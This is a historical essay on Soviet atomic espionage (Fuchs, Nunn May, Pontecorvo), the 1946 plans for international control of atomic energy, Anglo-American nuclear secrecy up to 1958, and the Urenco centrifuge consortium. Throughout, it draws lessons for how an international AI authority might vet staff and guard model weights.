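Fuchs reached New York in December 1943 and worked there on the gaseous diffusion plant for enriching uranium. His new courier was Harry Gold, an American chemist. *A review of Atomic* (Dombey, 2010) quotes the instructions for their first meeting, in which Fuchs would hold a green book and a tennis ball, and Gold would wear gloves and carry a third glove. Gold later recalled receiving information from Fuchs five times, twice in New York in 1944 and three times in Massachusetts and Santa Fe in 1945.

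Fuchs's official task in New York was to calculate how disturbances in the flow of gas would affect the plant's output. He needed to know the number and size of the plant's stages, their temperatures and pressures, and the planned production of uranium-235. Manson Benedict, who led process development at Kellex, the company designing the plant, told the Joint Committee that none of the British studies was vital to the plant's success. But he thought that what Fuchs had learned could save the Soviet Union years of development.

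American managers normally limited such damage by telling each group only about its own part of the project, but British theorists had worked on every part. Karl Cohen, who directed theoretical work on diffusion at Columbia University, believed that by the end of 1943 Fuchs understood the whole project about as well as its most senior Americans. Cohen thought Fuchs knew the theory well enough to reconstruct the diffusion program from scattered pieces.

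Fuchs worked at Los Alamos from August 1944 to June 1946. In April 1945 Moscow told its New York office that his information was "of great value". It covered the explosive method of setting off the bomb and electromagnetic enrichment, a subject on which Moscow had received nothing before. He also knew the early ideas for a hydrogen bomb. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, later wrote that the British had access to all its information and reports, even in areas where they did not work. Fakley describes narrower access, with plutonium chemistry and metallurgy closed to the British. If Oppenheimer was right, barring British scientists from working in a section may have done little to keep its information from them.

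### How investigators found him

American codebreakers had begun to read Soviet intelligence cables from the war, in a project called Venona. The cables mentioned a source with the code name REST, later changed to CHARLES. Dombey explains how investigators worked out who he was:

- CHARLES knew about bomb design and uranium enrichment, which left very few candidates. Peierls was one of them, and he had a Russian wife.
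- A cable of November 1944 mentioned that CHARLES had a sister and had flown to Chicago. Fuchs had a sister in Massachusetts and had visited Chicago on official business late that year, while Peierls stayed at Los Alamos.
- Another cable said that REST had supplied a report numbered MSN-12. Fuchs had written it.

By September 1949 investigators were sure that Fuchs was the spy. They could not use the cables in court, partly because that would have revealed that the Americans were reading them, so they needed a confession. To keep Fuchs from becoming suspicious, Harwell promoted him and raised his salary. William Skardon of MI5 then interviewed him patiently until he confessed. On 1 March 1950, after a trial of about an hour and a half, a judge sentenced him to 14 years in prison, of which he served a little over nine.

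### The 1947 conference on declassification

While still a spy, Fuchs also took part in discussions among Britain, Canada and the United States about which atomic secrets to release. The three governments had developed a guide to declassifying their shared wartime work, but officials were interpreting it differently. In October 1947 a British office in Washington asked the US Atomic Energy Commission to clear Fuchs for a conference on the guide. The commission agreed by letter about two weeks later.

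The conference ran from 14 to 16 November, and on the last day Fuchs attended a subcommittee discussion of weapons and the work at Los Alamos. The Canadians were not included because they had not shared in that work. Robert Bacher, an atomic energy commissioner who also attended, told the Joint Committee that the discussion was mostly about the meaning of words and phrases, and that Fuchs heard nothing he had not already known from Los Alamos. Fuchs also spent 70 minutes at the Argonne laboratory near Chicago, where his hosts had permission to show him only two instruments already described in a journal.

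Bacher had welcomed the event on the commission's behalf and was defending it, but his account is plausible because Fuchs had worked on the bomb for nearly two years. A spy could still learn from the discussion, for example, which facts the Americans most wanted to keep secret. He could also argue for releasing facts that Moscow wanted confirmed, or for withholding facts that would help other countries. There is no evidence that Fuchs did either. Nevertheless, an AI authority should vet the people who decide what to publish as carefully as those who guard the model weights.

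### Alan Nunn May

May was British by birth and had earned his doctorate at Cambridge under Chadwick. *The Viennese Connection* (Brown, 2009) reconstructs his case from MI5 files. MI5 had noticed him in February 1938, when he attended a communist meeting in a pub. He joined Tube Alloys in 1942 and moved to the Montreal laboratory the next year. Britain gave the Americans a written assurance about him, as it did for Fuchs.

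At Montreal, May knew the full design of the Canadian reactor. He also visited the Chicago laboratory at least three times in 1944, once for about a month, and learned how its reactors worked. The visits bothered Groves, who asked Chadwick in December to reconsider them. Chadwick interviewed May and reported in January 1945 that he was "exceptionally reliable and close-mouthed". Around the same time, Moscow told its military intelligence officer in Ottawa to contact May.

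May gave the Soviets a survey of atomic research in the United States and Canada. He also gave them samples of about a milligram of slightly enriched uranium and a tenth of a milligram of uranium-233, an artificial isotope that can sustain a chain reaction.

The Americans and British learned of this because Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected in September 1945 with about 100 documents. Chadwick wanted the Canadians to detain May. The security services preferred to let him go home, hoping to catch the Soviet agent he was due to meet outside the British Museum on 7 October. But all of Gouzenko's documents went to Kim Philby, who headed the British intelligence section responsible for countering Soviet espionage and was himself a Soviet agent. Philby warned Moscow, and May did not keep the appointment.

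When MI5 first questioned May in February 1946, he denied everything. Five days later, investigators told him they knew about the planned meeting, and he confessed. He pleaded guilty on 1 May, received a ten-year sentence, and served less than seven years.

People still disagree about how much harm May did. Dombey calls the samples useful but hardly of major importance, and cites a British official history that says May had no contact with weapon information. But shortly before his death, May admitted that he had first passed information in 1942, and that in Canada he had borrowed research reports from the laboratory's library for a Soviet agent to copy. The Montreal theorists alone wrote 80 secret reports. Brown points out that these contained most of the important ideas of modern reactor theory, so a set of copies would have greatly helped Soviet engineers. May had lied to investigators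 before, and nobody has shown which reports he took. Still, he had little reason to exaggerate his guilt at the end of his life, and the damage was probably greater than the court believed.

### Two disputed cases

Bruno Pontecorvo, an Italian physicist, joined the Montreal laboratory in 1943 and worked on the Chalk River reactor. He became a British citizen in 1948 and moved to Harwell. In September 1950 he disappeared with his wife and three children, traveling through Sweden and Finland to the Soviet Union, where he spent the rest of his life.

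The evidence that Pontecorvo was spying before he fled is circumstantial. He had communist relatives and had worked in Paris under Joliot, another communist. The Joint Committee thought his journey looked prearranged. It also argued that the Soviets would have needed a source on reactors, since Fuchs knew more about uranium than about making plutonium, and that Pontecorvo might have been that source. May could equally have been the source. The Joint Committee admitted that Pontecorvo might have betrayed nothing before his flight, but still ranked him as the second most harmful of the spies because the Soviets now had access to everything he knew.

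Pavel Sudoplatov, a former Soviet spy chief, named Pontecorvo as a source in a 1994 memoir. Memoirs by Soviet intelligence officers from that period are poor evidence. *Project SOLO and the Seborers* (Klehr and Haynes, 2019) describes how some of them promoted a Los Alamos spy called Perseus, whom Soviet or Russian intelligence had invented to protect a real one. Pontecorvo denied having spied, and no published decrypt or court record proves that he did, so he is not a confirmed spy. His flight was a serious loss whether or not he spied.

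The second disputed case is Engelbert Broda, an Austrian chemist and known communist who worked on Tube Alloys at Cambridge. In May 1943 MI5 concluded that there was a "definite risk" of his passing information to the party. The project's managers refused to send him abroad but kept him at Cambridge, where he had increasing contact with the more secret work. MI5 said in 1953 that it felt sure he had been a spy and had probably recruited May, but that it had no proof. Brown agrees that he spied. The British could evidently recognize a political risk, but they did not act on it with Fuchs as they did with Broda.

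### The Americans who spied

The clearest cases among people who worked on the project in North America are these:

| Spy | Background | Place of work | How the case came to light | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | German-born British citizen | New York, Los Alamos | Venona, then confession | 14-year sentence |
| Alan Nunn May | British-born | Montreal | Gouzenko's documents, then confession | 10-year sentence |
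| David Greenglass | American | Los Alamos | Statements by Gold and others | 15-year sentence |
| Theodore Hall | American | Los Alamos | Venona | No charges |
| Oscar Seborer | American | Oak Ridge, Los Alamos | FBI informant | Fled before discovery |
| Russell McNutt | American | Kellex, New York | Notes from KGB files | No charges |
| George Koval | American-born, trained in the Soviet Union | Oak Ridge, Dayton | Later FBI inquiries | Left in 1948 |

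Hall was a 19-year-old Harvard graduate when he met a Soviet contact in 1944. He handed over a report on Los Alamos and named its leading scientists. A decrypted cable gave his real name, but the government never charged him, and he later worked as a biophysicist at Cambridge in England. The public learned about him when the US released the Venona decrypts in 1995.

Greenglass was an Army machinist who made molds for the bomb's explosive lenses. He gave Gold sketches of them, and later a diagram and explanation of the whole bomb. But he could not supply a formula about the lenses when a Soviet official asked for it, so the Joint Committee placed him last of the four spies it ranked. His sketches could still have helped confirm what Fuchs had said.

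Seborer was an Army technician trained in electrical engineering who attended the first bomb test. He left the United States in 1951 with his brother, his brother's wife and her mother, and ended up in Moscow. The FBI discovered his spying in 1954 and 1955, when a communist lawyer told one of its informants that Seborer had handed over "the formula for the 'A' bomb". The claim may be a boast, because according to a 1947 Soviet message, Seborer's group had hardly done any work. Klehr and Haynes say only that he gave the Soviets something. Los Alamos National Laboratory still considers Fuchs by far the most damaging of its wartime spies.

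McNutt, an engineer, provided two plans of an enrichment plant but declined his handlers' requests to move to Oak Ridge. Koval had emigrated to the Soviet Union with his parents in the 1930s and returned as a trained military intelligence agent. The Army drafted him and put him to work monitoring radiation, which let him move around secret plants. Russia gave him a posthumous medal in 2007.

### Testing the claim against foreigners

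Three of the four known Soviet spies at Los Alamos were American. The historians Klehr and Haynes identified the third American, Seborer, only in 2019, and there may be others. After Fuchs's arrest, US Senator John Bricker said he had always opposed using foreign scientists on atomic projects. The Joint Committee's 1951 list seemed to support him, because it named three foreign scientists, Fuchs, Pontecorvo and May, but only one American with direct access to secrets.

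The proportion of spies appears higher among the British visitors than among the American staff. Fakley counted 19 people in the British team at Los Alamos, one of whom was a spy. If the laboratory had about 2,500 American staff, the three spies among them would be about 1 in 830. If four spies were distributed at random among all 2,519 people, the chance of at least one being among the 19 visitors would be 3 percent.

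But Britain had sent a few able scientists with wide access, the kind of people Soviet intelligence most wanted, and most of the Americans were not comparable to them. The Joint Committee estimated that about 200,000 people worked on the project in the three countries and that only a few hundred of them could have revealed sweeping and vital information. If the fair comparison is with a group of 300 Los Alamos scientists that includes the British, Greenglass and Seborer are left out, and the chance that at least one of the remaining two spies would be British rises to 12 percent.

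A single person can also change the result. If Chadwick had kept Fuchs in New York, as he tried to do in 1944, the rate among British visitors to Los Alamos would have been zero. Even if the list were complete, the numbers would be too small to show whether foreigners were more likely to spy.

If the United States had admitted no foreign scientists, Hall and Greenglass would still have been at Los Alamos, so Moscow would probably still have learned about the plutonium bomb. But it would not have had Fuchs's much better account of the bomb, or the details of the American diffusion plant. Foreign participation therefore caused what was probably the worst leak, though not most of the leaks. Fuchs had already been spying in Birmingham before he left for the United States. Moscow also had British-born sources in London, including John Cairncross, a civil servant who sent early reports on atomic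 research, and Melita Norwood, who worked for a metals research association involved in obtaining uranium.

The Joint Committee, which had no wish to excuse Fuchs, reported that American scientists almost unanimously believed that excluding their British and Canadian colleagues would have significantly delayed the bomb.

### Motives, and what vetting missed

Money mattered little to most of the spies. May took $500 and Fuchs took a few small payments. Greenglass took $850 while spying, and the money may have been a real inducement for him. Soviet officers pressed cash on their sources partly so that they could blackmail them later. Canada's Royal Commission on the Gouzenko case (1946) concluded that communist membership or sympathy was the "primary force" behind the spying.

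Fuchs said in his confession that he had been completely confident in Soviet policy and had believed the Western allies were letting Germany and Russia fight each other to the death. According to an extract in The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs confesses*, he first meant only to tell Moscow that work on a bomb was under way. He described keeping his friendships and his spying in separate compartments of his mind. May thought the Soviets, as allies, "ought to be informed". Hall said in the 1990s that he had feared an American monopoly. The Joint Committee also blamed a lack of contact with the liberal arts, which would have been of little use to a vetting officer trying to identify spies.

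Employers cannot identify beliefs like these by checking nationality. A nationality rule would have allowed the United States to employ Hall, Greenglass, Seborer and McNutt, and Britain to employ May. It would also have excluded loyal foreigners such as Peierls and Otto Frisch, whose calculation had started the British project. An AI authority would have the same difficulty, because an employee from any member state could think the authority's model should belong to the whole world, or only to the host.

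Checking political associations would have worked better in the 1940s. Fuchs, May and Greenglass all had communist connections that investigators could have found, and so did several of Seborer's relatives. The US Army missed Greenglass and Seborer even though no foreign government had vouched for them. The Army was hiring tens of thousands of people quickly, its security officers were also looking for German, Italian and Japanese agents, and the Soviet Union was an ally.

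But political checks produce both false alarms and missed spies. The physicist J. D. Bernal was a well-known communist who did secret work for Britain throughout the war. In December 1943 MI5 reported that it had found no leak from him and weighed the risk against his value. Fuchs and Pontecorvo had reputations for scrupulously obeying security rules, so a supervisor watching for carelessness would have noticed nothing.

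Britain responded to the Fuchs case by introducing positive vetting, in which investigators look into a person's background rather than only checking existing files. It also became more suspicious of scientists who were foreign-born or left-wing. Kassimeris and Price found that this damaged the careers of several people who had done nothing wrong. MI5 intercepted Peierls's letters and telephone calls and concluded there was no substantial doubt about his loyalty. The United States still told Britain in 1957 not to show him American classified information, so he gave up his consulting work at Harwell.

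### How much time the Soviet Union saved

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Estimates of how much earlier this was because of spying vary a good deal:

| Source of estimate | Whose information | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Groves and Oppenheimer | Fuchs | About 1 year |
| Joint Committee, 1951 | Fuchs, Pontecorvo, May and Greenglass | At least 18 months |
| William Laurence, *New York Times* science writer | Fuchs | 3 to 10 years |
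| Later historical work | Fuchs | 1 to 2 years |

In 1994 the Federation of American Scientists cited estimates that the spies as a group saved the Soviet Union about two years. All of these estimates depend on guessing how quickly Soviet physicists would have worked on their own.

The Joint Committee reasoned that the spies had helped the Soviet Union avoid expensive mistakes. For example, the United States had built plants for three methods of enriching uranium but relied almost entirely on gaseous diffusion after the war. Knowing this would have saved the Soviets money and effort, but it cannot explain much of what they gained before 1949, because their first bomb used plutonium. Information about the design of the American plutonium bomb, which Fuchs knew well, was probably more important for that first test.

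There are good reasons to doubt the highest estimates of how much the spying helped. According to Cook's *Radioactive Leak*, Lavrenti Beria, the head of the Soviet secret police, suspected in 1941 that early reports of Western atomic research were a trick to make the Soviet Union waste resources. The Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), summarizing David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb, says that Soviet leaders still felt no urgency in 1945, even though they knew a lot about the American project. Igor Kurchatov, the Soviet project's scientific director, could not tell his colleagues about the spying, so he suggested promising lines of research in meetings and they did the work independently.

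After Hiroshima, Stalin ordered a crash program, and Kurchatov followed the route the Americans had taken, but he still needed uranium. According to The New York Review of Books, the Soviets obtained it from East Germany and Czechoslovakia and used prisoners to mine new deposits in Central Asia. Spies could not have shortened that work much, so it seems more plausible that espionage saved the Soviets one or two years than ten.

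Fuchs probably helped less with the hydrogen bomb. He alerted the Soviets to the idea, but the American design he knew needed several kilograms of tritium, a rare form of hydrogen. Dombey notes that the United States was then making only tens of grams a year.

A stolen AI model could save a thief much more time than stolen bomb plans saved the Soviet Union. A copied model is already the finished product, whereas the Soviet Union had to build reactors and produce plutonium, and so needed another four years after Hiroshima to make a weapon.

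## From the 1946 plan for international ownership to the 1958 agreement with Britain

In 1946 the United States offered to put its atomic program under an international authority. This remains the only serious proposal to transfer a leading state's secret weapons program to international control. The Soviet Union refused the terms, so no plant or stockpile changed hands. But the Americans who drafted the plan had inside knowledge of the program, and they worked out in some detail how a transfer could proceed. That same summer Congress passed a law that denied even Britain access to the program, and Britain did not regain access until 1958.

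### What the authority would own

In January 1946 Dean Acheson's committee at the State Department asked five consultants for a plan. They were Robert Oppenheimer, three company executives, and David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency. They toured Oak Ridge and Los Alamos and finished in under eight weeks. The result was *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which historians usually call the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

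The consultants rejected the obvious approach, a ban with inspectors to enforce it. If countries could run their own enrichment plants for peaceful purposes, inspectors would have to prove that somebody was misusing a lawful plant. If only an international body could run such plants, the mere existence of a national one would be a violation. Barnard and colleagues therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would do all the dangerous work itself:

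- It would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium, and do the mining and refining.
- It would own and operate the plants that enriched uranium or made plutonium, including Oak Ridge and Hanford.
- It alone could do research on atomic explosives.

Countries and companies could do the rest under license, such as running research reactors and making medical isotopes. They could eventually run power stations on fuel leased from the Authority and "denatured", or mixed with material that made it hard to use in a bomb. Barnard and colleagues estimated that a country that diverted the fuel from one power station would need two or three years to make a few weapons. But the Authority would have to make the fuel in its own plants, which would generate about as much power as the licensed stations. It would therefore control roughly half of any large atomic power industry.

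Chips are the nearest AI equivalent of uranium ore, and an authority that controlled them could likewise treat any unlicensed training cluster as a violation. But companies and governments already own about 20 million frontier AI chips. The Authority would have had far less to take over in 1946, when only the United States had working plants for making bomb material.

### Where the plants would stand and who would run them

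All the important plants were in the United States, and Barnard and colleagues admitted that this left other countries relying on American goodwill. They wanted the charter to spread plants and stockpiles around the world in a "strategic balance", so that if one country seized the plants on its soil, others would have similar plants on theirs. They relied on this balance for protection because they did not expect the Authority to defend a plant against its host country, and thought a United Nations guard would be little more than a token.

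MacAskill's rule for putting half of an AI project's chips abroad follows the same reasoning. It would protect the partners less well, however, because a host that seized a data center where the model was already running could use the model the same day. Bernard Baruch, who presented the American proposal to the United Nations, estimated that a country that seized an atomic plant might need 12 months to make a bomb, or less if it had prepared in secret, which would have given its neighbors some time to respond.

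The Authority would recruit its staff internationally, taking their countries of origin into account. Barnard and colleagues argued that good scientists would join an organization that did its own research, but not one that only policed other people's research. The same staff would do both the research and the policing. An engineer who visited a licensed reactor to advise its operators could also tell if they were misusing it. This is a sensible way to get competent inspectors, and an AI authority could copy it by sending its own researchers to visit licensed laboratories.

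The plan would also have made security clearances unnecessary for staff. Once it was in full operation, Barnard and colleagues wrote, "there will no longer be secrets about atomic energy". An AI authority could not safely give up secrecy, because anyone with enough chips could run published weights.

### Disclosure in four stages

Other governments could not negotiate over a technology they did not understand. Barnard and colleagues thought the negotiators would need to know enough to see that the Americans had left out nothing important. Acheson's committee, which included Groves, Conant and Bush, set out four stages of disclosure in its covering letter. The AI equivalents below are only rough.

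| When | What the US would disclose | AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| During talks and ratification | The theory and description needed to judge the plan | What the model can do and how its owners guard it |
| When governments created the Authority | Most of the remaining science | Research findings |
| When the Authority took over production | Engineering know-how | Training code, data and records |
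| When the Authority began research on explosives | Bomb design | The weights and the most dangerous test results |

Acheson's committee estimated that the first stage of disclosures might save a well-equipped country up to a year of a five-year bomb program. The risk was modest because the negotiators would need only facts that were already public or that a committee of Manhattan Project scientists had recommended releasing eventually. Barnard and colleagues warned that too much caution in later stages could prevent the Authority from ever beginning to operate.

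Control of physical things would also pass in stages, beginning with raw materials. The plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs at the outset. American plants would stay where they were during the transition, so the country would still be ahead if the arrangement collapsed. Barnard and colleagues offered this to reassure Americans, but it gave other countries a reason to worry, because they would have to admit foreign geologists and give up control of their uranium while the United States still had its bombs.

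Staging would work less well for AI, because in the last stage the host would hand over a finished product instead of instructions for making one. The host would want to delay that stage as long as possible, and its partners would worry that the model would be out of date by then.

### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the proposal to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, Truman trusted him to defend American interests. In his speech of 14 June, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch kept most of the consultants' structure but changed or added several terms:

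- The Authority would have "managerial control or ownership" of dangerous activities, which left room for national owners.
- The treaty would set penalties in advance for offenses such as possessing a bomb illegally or seizing one of the Authority's plants.
- No permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator.
- The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its full know-how only after the control system was working.

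Five days later the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Governments would first sign a treaty banning atomic weapons, and could work out the details of control afterwards. Smith, the US ambassador in Moscow, reported to Washington that the treaty would also require the destruction of existing stocks.

In a February 1947 speech, printed in the UN Security Council's *Security Council Official Records* (1947), Gromyko argued that the plan would prolong the American monopoly, because the United States could go on making bombs until everyone had accepted its entire system. He also objected to giving an international body the right to own and manage plants. He agreed that violators must be punished and was willing to let inspectors decide by majority vote. But the UN Charter required the five great powers to agree on sanctions, and he thought removing this veto would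 treat them as likely violators from the start.

His first objection was strong, because Baruch's terms required every other country to accept controls before the United States gave up anything of military value. The dispute over the veto probably mattered less than either side claimed. If a great power had seized the Authority's plants, the others would have had to decide whether to fight it, whatever the voting rules were.

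On 30 December 1946, the commission approved a report based on Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, *New York Herald Tribune*, 1946). The Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council. According to OSTI's *international control*, a US Energy Department history, the plan had effectively failed by early 1947. Talks continued into 1948, when the United States proposed suspending the commission's work.

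Better drafting would probably not have saved the plan. Stalin had ordered a crash program to build a bomb in August 1945. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, based on Stalin's papers, reports that he approved a Soviet proposal for permanent international control in November 1946, after the Americans had criticized the lack of one. His approval looks more like an effort to win the argument than an effort to reach a deal. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. The United States did not want to lose its main deterrent, because it was bringing its troops home from Europe while Soviet troops remained.

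Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) found in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that radical plans for control can attract wide support, but that this support may be shallow or cynical. The failure in 1946 is therefore good evidence about relations between rivals, but not about whether the Authority would have worked. The nine governments in the illustrative case would trust each other more than Truman and Stalin did, but they would still have to decide whether the host hands over its program before its partners give up theirs.

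### How Congress cut off Britain

Britain had less reason to expect trouble, because in November 1945 Truman, Attlee and Mackenzie King, the Canadian prime minister, had agreed on "full and effective co-operation in the field of atomic energy". By April 1946, American and British officials disagreed about what this meant. Attlee urged Mackenzie King to support a strong interpretation, but Mackenzie King declined, according to papers published by the U.S. Department of State.

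Meanwhile Congress was working on a bill by Senator Brien McMahon to move the atomic program from the Army to a civilian commission. The bill originally offered some prospect of exchanging scientific information with other countries, Brown notes in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*. In February 1946, the public learned of the Soviet spy ring in Canada. Senators changed the title of the bill's section on information from "Dissemination" to "Control". In April they added the category of Restricted Data, and the House later added FBI checks and the death penalty for the worst disclosures, as Wellerstein recounts in *liminal 1946* (2013). Truman signed the bill on 1 August.

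The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* banned exports of bomb material. It also ruled out sharing information on industrial uses until there were "effective and enforceable safeguards" against military use. It made no exception for Britain or Canada.

The spy affair hardened the law, though it may not have been decisive. Bush, Groves and Secretary of State James Byrnes had opposed the terms of cooperation with Britain months before the news broke, and many Americans already believed that the United States should keep the bomb to itself. But the news came at a bad time for Britain, because one of the spies, Alan Nunn May, was a British scientist. His defense of his actions also sounded much like American scientists' case for international control. According to Brown, this resemblance cast doubt on the American scientists' judgment as well.

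The act's drafters apparently did not know what Roosevelt had promised. The Senate had not seen the Quebec Agreement, according to the encyclopedia article *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. McMahon reportedly told Churchill in 1952, "If we had seen this Agreement, there would have been no McMahon Act." Roosevelt had also hidden the 1944 promise of postwar collaboration from his own government. But Groves and Bush knew about the Quebec Agreement, so the administration could have told Congress.

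McMahon may have been flattering his guest. When members of Congress learned of the agreement in 1947, they were uneasy that Britain had a right of consent over American use of the bomb. If they had been told a year earlier, they might just as easily have passed a tougher law.

However, section 8 of the act let any later treaty that the Senate approved, or later agreement that Congress approved, override conflicting parts of the law. An Atomic Development Authority could therefore have received American secrets legally, while Britain could not, because its agreements were older and Congress had never approved them.

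Britain responded by building its own bomb. The law that kept American secrets from this ally had also given it a strong reason to start a separate program. Attlee's government made the decision secretly in January 1947, without its main economic ministers. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, argued that Britain could not accept an American monopoly and needed a bomb with "the bloody Union Jack on top of it".

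### The 1948 understanding and the spy cases

The growing American program was critically short of uranium, and Britain was receiving half of what the Belgian Congo shipped. After the diplomat George Kennan judged the UN talks worthless in August 1947, the United States reopened negotiations with Britain and Canada.

The result was an informal understanding in January 1948, known as the modus vivendi. The United States got more uranium and an end to Britain's right of consent, and gave Britain technical information in return. Officials justified the exchange under the 1946 act by arguing that it would help American "common defense and security", which let them avoid asking Congress to change the law.

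The arrangement relied on a generous reading of the law and could not survive much controversy. The Pentagon doubted that Britain was a safe place for atomic plants. Sharing anything about plutonium production became contentious when Donald Maclean, a British embassy official who was also a Soviet spy, told the Americans that Britain was going to make weapons.

The first Soviet bomb test, in August 1949, ended the American monopoly, and Britain pressed for complete collaboration. The two sides were still talking when Klaus Fuchs confessed early in 1950. Acheson, by then secretary of state, wrote that the talks went into a "deep freezer" for the rest of his time in office. Brown thinks a joint program was unlikely even before the confession, because the United States had already got what it wanted from the modus vivendi.

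Bruno Pontecorvo disappeared that autumn, and the British government designed its inquiry to avoid further damage to the talks. Maclean defected in 1951. American officials even resented May's early release from prison.

Their distrust of British vetting was reasonable after so many failures, but the freeze could not recover what the spies had already passed to Moscow. An AI authority could easily face a similar crisis, in which one member's citizen steals secrets and the host suspends all eight partners. The treaty would need to specify who loses access after a spy case and for how long.

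### Why access returned in 1958

Churchill returned to office in 1951 hoping to shame the Americans into sharing what he saw as a joint achievement. He made no progress with Truman. Eisenhower was more sympathetic and thought the 1946 act treated NATO allies unreasonably.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which replaced the 1946 act, let the government tell allies about the size, effects and use of atomic weapons so that they could plan their defenses, but it did not let the government share weapon designs. Britain gained little, partly because Lewis Strauss, Eisenhower's atomic adviser, was less willing to share than the president.

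Britain decided to build a hydrogen bomb in the same year. In 1956 the US Air Force agreed to share some of its target plans with British bomber crews, and the two governments tentatively agreed to station American Thor missiles in Britain. The Suez crisis interrupted these talks until early 1957.

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to the United States. Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, wrote to Eisenhower, a wartime friend, to suggest that they pool their efforts. British officials also won over Strauss while he was passing through London. On 25 October Eisenhower promised to seek closer cooperation between the two countries' scientists.

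Congress amended the law on 2 July 1958 to let the government share weapon designs and supply material for bombs, but only with an ally that had made "substantial progress" on atomic weapons, which in practice meant Britain. The two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement the next day, and it took effect on 4 August, after Congress had a month to object. A 1959 amendment to the agreement let Britain trade plutonium for American enriched uranium and tritium.

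Sputnik best explains the timing of this change, since Eisenhower made his promise three weeks after the launch. But military cooperation had been growing since 1956, so Sputnik sped up a process that was already under way. People often credit the British hydrogen bomb instead, but Britain's first fully successful test came on 8 November, two weeks after the promise.

Britain was eligible because it had its own nuclear weapons. By 1958 the United States had much less to lose by sharing designs with a country that could already build such weapons, and it could save an ally from repeating expensive work. American scientists could also learn from the British program.

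Having nuclear weapons was probably not enough to secure such an agreement, since France tested an atomic bomb in 1960 and a hydrogen bomb in 1968 but never obtained one as broad as Britain's. Trust between governments, shared military plans and American bases in Britain must have mattered too. Macmillan's friendship with Eisenhower helped, though Churchill had also been Eisenhower's wartime friend and had achieved far less.

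Britain regained access to the most sensitive secrets only after it had shown it could manage without them, which is discouraging for countries that hope to join an AI program instead of building one. If a host followed the same policy today, its partners would first have to develop leading models of their own, and an international authority is partly meant to prevent that race.

The Mutual Defence Agreement is still in force. The two governments used to renew its provisions on transfers of material and equipment every few years, but in 2024 they removed the expiry date. The agreement has lasted through many changes of government, which is good evidence that two countries can share very dangerous secrets under a public agreement that their legislatures could examine. Each country keeps its own weapons, laboratories and staff, so the agreement is not a precedent for joint ownership.

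The agreement could also obstruct an AI transfer because it bars each government from passing the other's secrets to a third country or an international organization without authorization. If the United States were the host and had trained its model on weapons laboratory files that included British information, it would probably need Britain's permission before letting the other seven partners use the model.

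## Urenco, a secret technology run by three governments

Urenco is a closer precedent for joint ownership. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany set up the company in the early 1970s to enrich uranium for power stations, using a classified technology that each had been developing separately. It still operates, and the British and Dutch governments each own a third of it, while German utilities own the rest. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working for a Dutch subcontractor, stole Urenco's designs in one of the most damaging thefts in nuclear history.

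### Why centrifuge designs are secret

A gas centrifuge is a thin-walled cylinder that spins uranium gas at very high speed. Molecules containing uranium-238 are almost 1 percent heavier than those containing uranium-235, so they gather near the wall and leave the gas at the center slightly richer in uranium-235. One machine separates very little, so engineers connect thousands of them in stages. The same machines can make reactor fuel or, with more stages, bomb material.

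The physics of the centrifuge is in textbooks, but the engineering that keeps the cylinder spinning for years without breaking is secret. A centrifuge plant is much easier to hide than the gaseous diffusion plants of the Manhattan Project because it needs far less space and electricity.

### What the treaty shares

The three governments signed their treaty at Almelo, in the Netherlands, on 4 March 1970. The text, in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971), creates a Joint Committee with one representative from each country. All its decisions must be unanimous, and it can give the company binding instructions. But the treaty leaves several important powers with individual governments:

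| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Sending information or equipment outside the three countries | Joint Committee |
| Where to build major plants | Joint Committee |
| Common rules on classification and security | Joint Committee |
| Lowering the secrecy of a file one country supplied | The country that supplied it |
| Clearing a citizen of a member country | That citizen's own government |
| Investigating and prosecuting a leak | The country where it happened |

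The clearance rules are simpler than the American ones. To enter a restricted area at Almelo, a British engineer needs a British clearance and a letter sent in advance, stating what the visit covers, how long it lasts and the highest classification level the engineer may see. The Dutch do not vet the engineer again. Each country protects its partners' files as it would its own and must meet an agreed minimum standard.

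The treaty also required each country to give the joint company a free license to its existing inventions. A panel of one person from each country would later judge how much those inventions had contributed to the first joint plant design, and the company would pay royalties accordingly. An AI authority could pay a host for its research in the same way, so that an argument over the price need not delay the handover.

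Any member may leave on a year's notice once the treaty has been in force for ten years. The duties to keep the secrets and not to help other countries get nuclear weapons continue until the governments agree on replacements. An AI treaty would need a similar clause.

### How Khan reached the designs

In May 1972 Khan, who had studied in Delft and Leuven, joined FDO, an engineering laboratory that worked for Urenco's Dutch partner. The security check was very light, according to Time's *How another country is joining the nuclear club*. Khan said on a questionnaire that he planned to become a Dutch citizen. Within a week of starting work he visited the Almelo plant, according to a Carnegie Endowment timeline (2005).

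Nonproarchive's *Part 1* (2021), a summary of a British government file on the affair, describes what he could see. He spent 16 days translating details of a German centrifuge and several days in a part of the Almelo site nicknamed the "brain box". Someone saw him carrying a writing pad in the production area. FDO let him take documents home to translate, with his wife's help.

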